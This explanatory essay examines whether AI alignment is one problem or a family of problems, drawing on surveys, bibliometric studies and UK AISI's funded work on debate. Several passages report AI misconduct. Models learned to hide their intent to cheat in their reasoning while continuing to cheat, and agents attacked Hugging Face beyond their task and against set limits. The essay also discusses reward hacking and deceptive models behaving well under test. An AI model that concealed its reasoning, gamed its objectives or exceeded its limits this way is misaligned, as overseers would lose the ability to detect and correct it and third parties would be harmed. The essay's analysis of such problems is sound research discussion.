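The fourth step is the weakest, because there is more than one way to reduce hallucinations. Imagine a model that knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the rest. Its developers could halve the number of false answers by teaching it more facts or by teaching it to admit ignorance:

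| | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Model that learns more facts | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 20 | 20 |

A model can get better at recognising the limits of its knowledge without learning more facts about the world. This might help a scheming system too, but people who worry about takeover also want systems to be honest about what they know. How much the two ideals conflict here depends on the method.

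People who worry about takeover may also object less to added competence than the example suggests. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Most disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance AI capabilities, but they expected their colleagues to agree. Alignment researchers may therefore attribute this objection to one another more often than they hold it.

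Another of Jha and colleagues' examples has more evidence to support it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. If a model sometimes writes that it intends to cheat on a task, developers who penalise such passages will get reasoning that looks better. But OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that this kind of training can teach a model to hide its intent and keep cheating, which removes a valuable warning sign for anyone worried about takeover. A model that keeps cheating is not reliable either, so takeover avoidance conflicts here only with a poor measure of reliability, which is how good the model's reasoning looks.

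### Do the ideals mostly converge?

One could object that such conflicts are rare and that the ideals usually support one another. Jha and colleagues accept that they support one another in some cases. For example, removing harmful material from the training data can reduce both social harms and the risk of takeover, while leaving the model almost as useful. Tests by outside evaluators can also serve several ideals.

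The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 would also count as a failure under all three ideals, because the agents went beyond their task, attacked a third party and ignored limits that people had set. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and called it a "misalignment incident". Agents recognised that nobody had intended them to attack an outside company, but they continued.

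Jha and colleagues reply that even outside tests can serve different goals. A test for bias against ethnic groups does not show whether a model can copy itself to other computers. An official who orders an "alignment audit" without knowing this could easily get the wrong one. They conclude that anyone who believes the ideals broadly complement one another needs to argue for it, and they have found no such argument in the published literature.

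This reply shows that the ideals are different, which people who expect convergence already accept. An auditor with enough time could run both tests. Jha and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that the ideals are broadly complementary, but nobody has shown how often they conflict either. They suggest measuring how often techniques that reduce hallucinations also improve abilities that a model would need for deception. Those results would be more useful than further examples, which both sides can supply.

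Jha and colleagues also go too far when they compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. A system could be reliable, good for society and uninterested in taking over, even though some of the means of achieving these ideals conflict. Similarly, a drug that lowers blood pressure may damage the kidneys, but a patient can still have both a healthy heart and healthy kidneys, and doctors can still have a single aim in treating the patient.

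A single aim for alignment would need to cover all three ideals. One candidate comes from *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which defines the problem in the terms economists use for delegation. A principal, such as a homeowner, gives a task to an agent, such as a builder, who may have other aims or know things the principal doesn't. The three ideals could then describe the same problem for different principals: the developer, society, and humanity as a whole.

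This is a helpful way to see what the ideals have in common. But homeowners have the same problem with builders, so that doesn't set alignment apart. The common structure also doesn't settle whose wishes count when the principals disagree, as when a gambling company and its customers' families want different things from the company's recommender system.

### Who writes with whom

We might expect people who work on different problems to work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for such a separation between two communities that both want AI aligned with human values. Safety researchers mostly study how to control advanced systems and prevent catastrophes, while ethics researchers mostly study present harms, such as discrimination.

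Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "gender bias". A language model then removed papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

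They scored each author by combining the scores of their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 were mixed. So although few papers combine safety and ethics terms, about half of these authors have used both.

The best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the collaborators as people who work exclusively on one or the other. But on their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written one of these papers together, since it would have to score both 1 and 0, so the other 17% of collaborations should not exist. Most likely, the calculation put mixed authors on whichever side they leaned towards. If there are only two groups, the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) give exactly 83.1% overall, which fits this explanation.

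If this is right, the method produces part of the separation. Suppose two authors have two papers each, including one they wrote together that is purely about safety. Even if their other papers are purely about ethics, each author averages 0.5. Neither can lean towards ethics, so they cannot end up on opposite sides. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't correct the problem, because random labels don't depend on which papers two people share. A better method would classify each pair of co-authors by the papers they didn't write together.

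Another claim in the study's summary is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities. The detailed results are about authors instead, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. This suggests that a few well-connected people connect the whole network, and that they are hardly more important to the links between safety and ethics than to the links between any other two groups in it.

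The lengths of these chains are better evidence of separation. A chain of at most five steps connects 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. However, such a chain connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

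An analysis of co-authorship can't show whether the two communities' aims conflict. Dentists and eye doctors rarely write papers together, though their aims don't conflict, and scientists who disagree sometimes run a joint experiment to find out who is right. The study also groups task reliability with takeover avoidance, since its safety terms include both "human feedback" and "existential risk", so it can't show whether people with those two ideals work separately.

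### What counts as harm

Researchers' aims are easier to see in the content of their papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their main focus. The share focused on safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,300), overtaking the share focused on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

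Some of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, so most ethics papers would be expected to mention such harms. The low figure for safety is more informative because it suggests that most safety researchers present their problem as one of model behavior, even if they ultimately care about people. In 94% of the safety papers, the evidence came from automated measurements.

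Roytburg and Miller describe each community's complaint about the other. Many ethics researchers think that speculation about catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that a demand for justice is too vague to build into a system. These disputes are partly about values, but Jha and colleagues think they are also about facts. They argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must find it implausible. That doesn't follow, since someone could take the risk seriously and still think that present harms are more urgent or easier to reduce. But many critics do find a takeover implausible, and evidence that it was likely could change their priorities without changing their values.

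The two communities also share some problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) identifies several and recommends that safety and ethics researchers start from these instead of confronting or ignoring one another. One of Roytburg and Miller's examples is supervision. Ethics researchers want someone to be accountable when a system refuses a loan, and safety researchers want people to stay in charge of systems more capable than they are. Both need ways for people to supervise a system they don't fully understand.

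### Differences of method

Other divisions in the field have little to do with what the problem is. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) describe a deep split between behavioural researchers, who examine a model's inputs and outputs, and representational researchers, who examine the activity inside it. They rely mainly on complaints in reviews about separate terminology and poor communication, and they don't measure how often the two groups work together.

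Each approach might make up for the other's weaknesses. Behavioural tests measure what users get, but a deceptive model could behave well whenever it detected a test. Looking inside the model might reveal the deception, but this is difficult in large models and mostly finds concepts that researchers already know to look for. Reis and La Cava illustrate the danger of using only one approach with a cleaner who removes insects by the light of a ceiling lamp. An inspector using the same lamp will miss the insects left under the sofa, where the light doesn't reach. They therefore recommend checking a model with different methods from the ones used to train it.

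This advice makes sense only if both sides are looking for the same thing, so the split is a good example of people approaching one problem in different ways. The split also has a practical cause. Many leading developers keep their models' weights private, so most outside researchers can study only the models' behaviour.

Judging by publication counts, alignment researchers seem to be mostly doing one thing. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, searched Google Scholar for four kinds of alignment research and found that 82.9% of the 2025 total was what they call "general alignment". This includes training a model on people's judgements of its answers and other methods that usually reduce what people want to a single score. The remaining papers were about keeping several objectives separate, representing disagreement between people, or dealing with ambiguity,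 for instance by asking the user a question.

The 82.9% figure is less impressive than it looks. The data for 2025 cover only January. None of the four searches was for work on interpretability or deception, so the figure is a share of the papers they found, not of all alignment research. The search for general alignment also included any paper that mentioned language models and "instruction tuning", which would include a paper on training a model to summarise medical records. The smaller categories also grew by a factor of three or four between 2022 and 2025.

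Even an accurate count of this kind would only measure how popular a technique is. Developers can train a model on human judgements to make it more helpful, less racist or less willing to deceive people, so researchers who share the technique may have any of these three ideals.

### What researchers say when asked

No survey so far seems to have directly asked alignment researchers what they think the problem is, which would be the simplest way to find out whether they share one. Berg and colleagues came closest. Their respondents generally thought that the field was not on track to solve alignment, and that current projects left many plausible approaches unexplored. More than 55% wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary. Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and tests of AI systems, and least about theory. When asked what their colleagues thought, they predicted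 this ranking accurately.

People who can predict one another's priorities probably have similar ideas about what the work is for. However, Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of their survey respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the risk of an AI takeover. Ethics researchers were unlikely to see the post. The survey also dates from early 2024, and the field has grown a lot since then.

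*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed a much larger group, most of whom do not work on alignment. Participants read a version of the problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a very capable system will carry out a request to the letter, even if the result is not what the person intended. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on. Russell's warning applies to both a chatbot that takes a request too literally and a superintelligent system that ruins the world, so people could agree with it while thinking of different problems.

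In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. A third of all respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem.

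On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers in Field's sample gave an average of 1.3 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 2.9 for academics. The safety researchers seem to agree strongly with one another, but their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme.

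*Expert Survey* (2025) asks how important and how tractable each of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security is. This is useful to funders, but people can rank the areas without thinking that they belong to one problem. A better survey for finding out whether researchers share a problem would describe particular cases, such as the recommender system that makes people angrier, and ask which are failures of alignment. It would also ask what result would convince respondents that the problem had been solved.

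### One problem, a family or a word?

Task reliability and takeover avoidance come closest to being the same problem. In both cases, researchers know roughly what the system should do and want to make sure it does. The main difference is how they can check. A chatbot that ignores its instructions fails visibly, but a system planning a takeover might behave perfectly until it is too late, so researchers who expect this will not accept good behaviour as proof of success.

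Social judiciousness is a separate question, because a system can do exactly what its developers intended and still make society worse. Misalignment can mean a departure from a target or a harmful outcome, and Großmann separates the two. Suppose developers in 2000 had wanted a better neural network, and their AI system had invented the transformer, which today's language models use. By their standards, the system would have been aligned. If transformers later did great harm, someone who judged by outcomes would have to call the system misaligned in retrospect. Researchers can detect a departure from a target by comparing the system's behaviour with a standard they fixed in advance, but to detect a harmful outcome they have to follow what happens in society, perhaps for decades.

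Yet better supervision would help with all of these problems, and better ways of looking inside a model might too. An event like the attack on Hugging Face also matters to people with any of the three ideals. Alignment is therefore best described as a family of related problems. It is not yet a problem agenda in Love's sense, because researchers haven't agreed on how the questions fit together or on what an adequate answer must include.

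So people can also seem to disagree about whether the problem is close to a solution when they mean different problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes, wants to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". A company might announce that its new chatbot is well aligned, meaning that it follows instructions and rarely offends anyone, and this could be true even if the problem the institute has in mind is still unsolved.

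## How is the alignment problem divided among disciplines?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to turn the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong aims into problems for machine learning researchers that were "ready for experimentation today". They thought arguments about superintelligent agents often became speculative and imprecise, so they wrote about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected.

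### Five problems and a cleaning robot

They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster | The objective leaves something out |
| Reward hacking | Disable its vision so that it finds no mess | A trick satisfies the objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't keep asking whose things are whose | The right objective is too expensive to check often |
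| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | The robot does harm while learning |
| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | Conditions differ from those in training |

Each problem leads to technical questions. To discourage side effects, a designer could subtract points for any change from the office's original state, but the robot would then have a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This works better, but a robot carrying a heavy box may cause an accident if it suddenly does nothing. The penalty also depends on how the robot describes the world, since a spinning fan could count as unchanging or as constantly changing. A student of reinforcement learning can work on these difficulties without an opinion about superintelligence.

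The list is still in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the 2016 article as the source of scalable oversight. But Amodei and colleagues sorted the problems by what had gone wrong with an objective function or with learning. These are machine learning concepts, so an economist or a psychologist would need the problems restated in the terms of their own field.

### The Alignment Project

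The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research in many disciplines. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wanted more experts in complexity theory and other theoretical fields to work on safety, including people who had never worked on it before (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*).

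UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards in February 2026. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It had grown from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and £5.6 million of the total came from OpenAI.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines the alignment problem as two challenges: how to stop AI systems from endangering our collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It then arranges its research questions by discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own area instead of reading everything. This makes it easy for a newcomer to start, but it also means that a complexity theorist could win a grant without learning what the cognitive scientists are working on.

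### What complexity theorists are asked

Most of UK AISI's questions for complexity theorists concern debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person judges which won. Each system can keep attacking the weakest part of the other's argument until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle.

Some of the questions in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* are about prover-estimator debate, a 2025 version of debate in which the computation required depends on several factors, such as the number of steps in an argument. UK AISI asks whether theorists can remove one of these factors or show that the bound is already tight. It also suspects that one slow algorithm is unavoidable, and asks theorists to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample". Theorists can work on these questions without knowing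 how to train a language model, and they can tell when they have finished.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) produced a result of this kind in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In a version of their example, an AI system called Alice claims that a statistical method is justified because 66 of 99 published papers support it, and everyone agrees to go by the majority. If the method is not justified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims about papers are false. A second system, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know which are false.

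If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it would fall to 2%. The new protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Otherwise Alice has to defend the claim Bob picked, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the first argument and 50 for the second. If Alice's original answer is wrong, she has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of losing a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so 300 repetitions would catch her more than 99% of the time. Checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it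 can use human judgement only by asking questions.

### What cognitive scientists are asked

Li and colleagues treat the human judge as a source of correct answers, whereas UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* starts from the fact that people make systematic mistakes. Developers train AI systems on people's ratings, although the system may know more about the task than the raters do. UK AISI asks how to get good training signals from such raters. For example, it asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters or let raters discuss an answer before rating it, and whether raters who have an AI assistant ignore it or follow it uncritically. It also asks how to keep auditors alert when nearly everything they check is harmless.

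Systematic mistakes matter because pooling judgements does not correct them. If 11 raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if a fluent wrong answer fools each rater 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more raters makes the training signal worse.

| | Complexity theory | Cognitive science |
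|---|---|---|
| Central question | When can a weak judge get the truth from stronger debaters? | How can fallible raters train a system that knows more than they do? |
| Vocabulary | Protocols, equilibria, bounds on queries | Bias, confidence, attention, the wisdom of crowds |
| An answer | A proof or a counterexample | A measured effect in an experiment with people |

The cognitive scientists' answers are harder to apply. An experimenter can't test whether a method makes raters more accurate without knowing which answers are right, so the experiments must use questions with known answers, but developers most need help with questions that nobody can answer.

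### Do solutions come back?

The obfuscated arguments problem is a good example of problem-feeding. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that when people debated one another in experiments, a dishonest debater could win with a long argument whose flaw was too hard to find. Complexity theorists took up the problem and developed prover-estimator debate, which avoids it when arguments are stable enough. UK AISI now wants cognitive scientists to test that protocol on people. As with Revelle and the oceans, it helped that someone knew both fields. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind worked on both the 2025 protocol and the improved one.

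Li and colleagues took their measure of sensitivity from earlier research on how many queries an algorithm needs, and existing theorems implied a special case of their lower bound. The earlier research did not provide a debate protocol, however, so their work was more than a continuation of it under a new name. It also gave theorists a new problem, because getting past the bound will require them to stop treating human judgement as a black box.

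Sometimes a newcomer argues that the field has asked the wrong question. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier theorists mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides. Developers want to use debate for training, and a winning strategy is useless if training never finds it. As learning theorists, Lechner and colleagues also expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by having learned facts that people haven't, rather than by solving harder computational problems. That would make learning theory more important than complexity theory.

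Lechner and colleagues studied how the judge's mistakes affect the learner. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, and 100 wrong labels cause not much more than 100 extra errors. In debate, the learner sees only the judge's verdict. They constructed cases in which a learner would make at most d errors with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause errors in proportion to d × k. If d is 10, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to about 1,000 errors. These are worst cases, but they give theorists a reason to care about what cognitive scientists learn about human error.

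The other awards are harder to judge. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design, the study of rules and incentives, to AI systems. Alignment has given them a new question, which is what changes when a designer can make an agent forget something. This has no real counterpart among human employees. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites Bergemann and Morris's work on how to make agents honest and obedient, but a citation in a survey of related work is weak evidence that anyone has used it.

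At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm that Silverstein developed with a colleague. Much of the project is about whether the algorithm works well at scale, which would interest any machine learning company. It becomes alignment research when they ask whether the algorithm can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation has similarly paid Ariel Procaccia, an expert on collective decisions, to study how to align an AI system with a group instead of one person. A useful test in such cases is whether the work would have gone differently if nobody had mentioned alignment.

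### People who change fields

Fellowships try to move researchers, as well as problems, between disciplines. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has brought natural and social scientists into alignment since 2022. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, were affiliates there when they applied computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics, to the architecture of language models. With colleagues, they showed that a small transformer's activations contained a map of what an ideal observer would believe about the process that generated its data. Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organisation.

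Daniel Murfet went further and gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment. But people hear mainly about successes like these, and fellowships can also support work that someone would have done anyway. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that some fellows in its AI governance programme entered "entirely new intellectual territory" and others extended their previous work. To judge a programme, one would want to know how many fellows did each, what they were working on a few years later, and whether anyone else had used their results.

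Whether newcomers stay also depends on money. UK AISI had planned to take applications for a second funding round in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

### Which subproblems matter?

A complexity theorist can check Li and colleagues' proof without being able to say how much it contributes to safe AI. Alignment has no accepted theory that would settle this, so funders have to rely on their own judgement. UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, and admits that many of its questions are about debate because its own team has worked on it. The forum post *PSA* argues that very little safety research is directly about aligning superintelligent systems, but concedes that people could disagree about which work counts.

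UK AISI has a plan for combining results. It wants theorists to prove "asymptotic guarantees", which say that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare if training goes on long enough and certain assumptions hold. Experiments in machine learning and cognitive science would test the assumptions, and a developer would combine the proofs and experimental results with other evidence to argue that a system is safe. One gap, which UK AISI recognises, is that making unsafe behaviour rare might not be enough. If a system fails at random on one task in 10,000, most failures will be harmless, but a system that can choose when to fail could fail on the tasks that matter most. The plan comes closer to being a problem agenda than anything the whole field has agreed on, but other funders and laboratories are free to ignore it.

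### Does the work accumulate?

Alignment researchers have argued on their forums about whether they build on one another's work. The pessimists say that if they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, they say, each talented newcomer seems to start in a new direction and get results that don't help the others. If every direction would take 30 years to succeed, adding more of them would not produce a solution any sooner.

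Others reply that some agendas, notably interpretability and scalable oversight, already have several groups working in parallel. Research on debate supports this reply. The 2020 experiments revealed a fault in the 2018 proposal, the 2025 protocol dealt with it for some problems, and Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantees for those problems.

Pursuing separate directions can also save time if nobody knows how long each will take. Suppose the time to success in each direction is random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success every year. With ten independent directions, the first success would come after three years on average, the same as if ten times as many people had worked on one direction with no loss of efficiency. The pessimists can answer that some steps have to happen in order. If every direction needs at least 20 years, followed by a random wait that averages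 ten, the first success among ten directions would still take 21 years on average.

Both calculations assume that researchers would recognise a success. But as long as they disagree about which results will hold for more capable systems, they could pursue ten directions and not know which had succeeded.

Irving, Murfet and others founded the non-profit Resolution in 2026 to try to help research in each direction benefit the others. Its founders note that no theoretical non-profit in alignment has yet changed how companies train their largest models. They plan to put several research areas in one organisation, because separate groups that exchange ideas every six months may manage only a few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. For example, learning theorists could work out whether training would ever reach the honest equilibrium that complexity theorists have proved to exist in debate.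 Lechner and colleagues identified much the same gap from outside.
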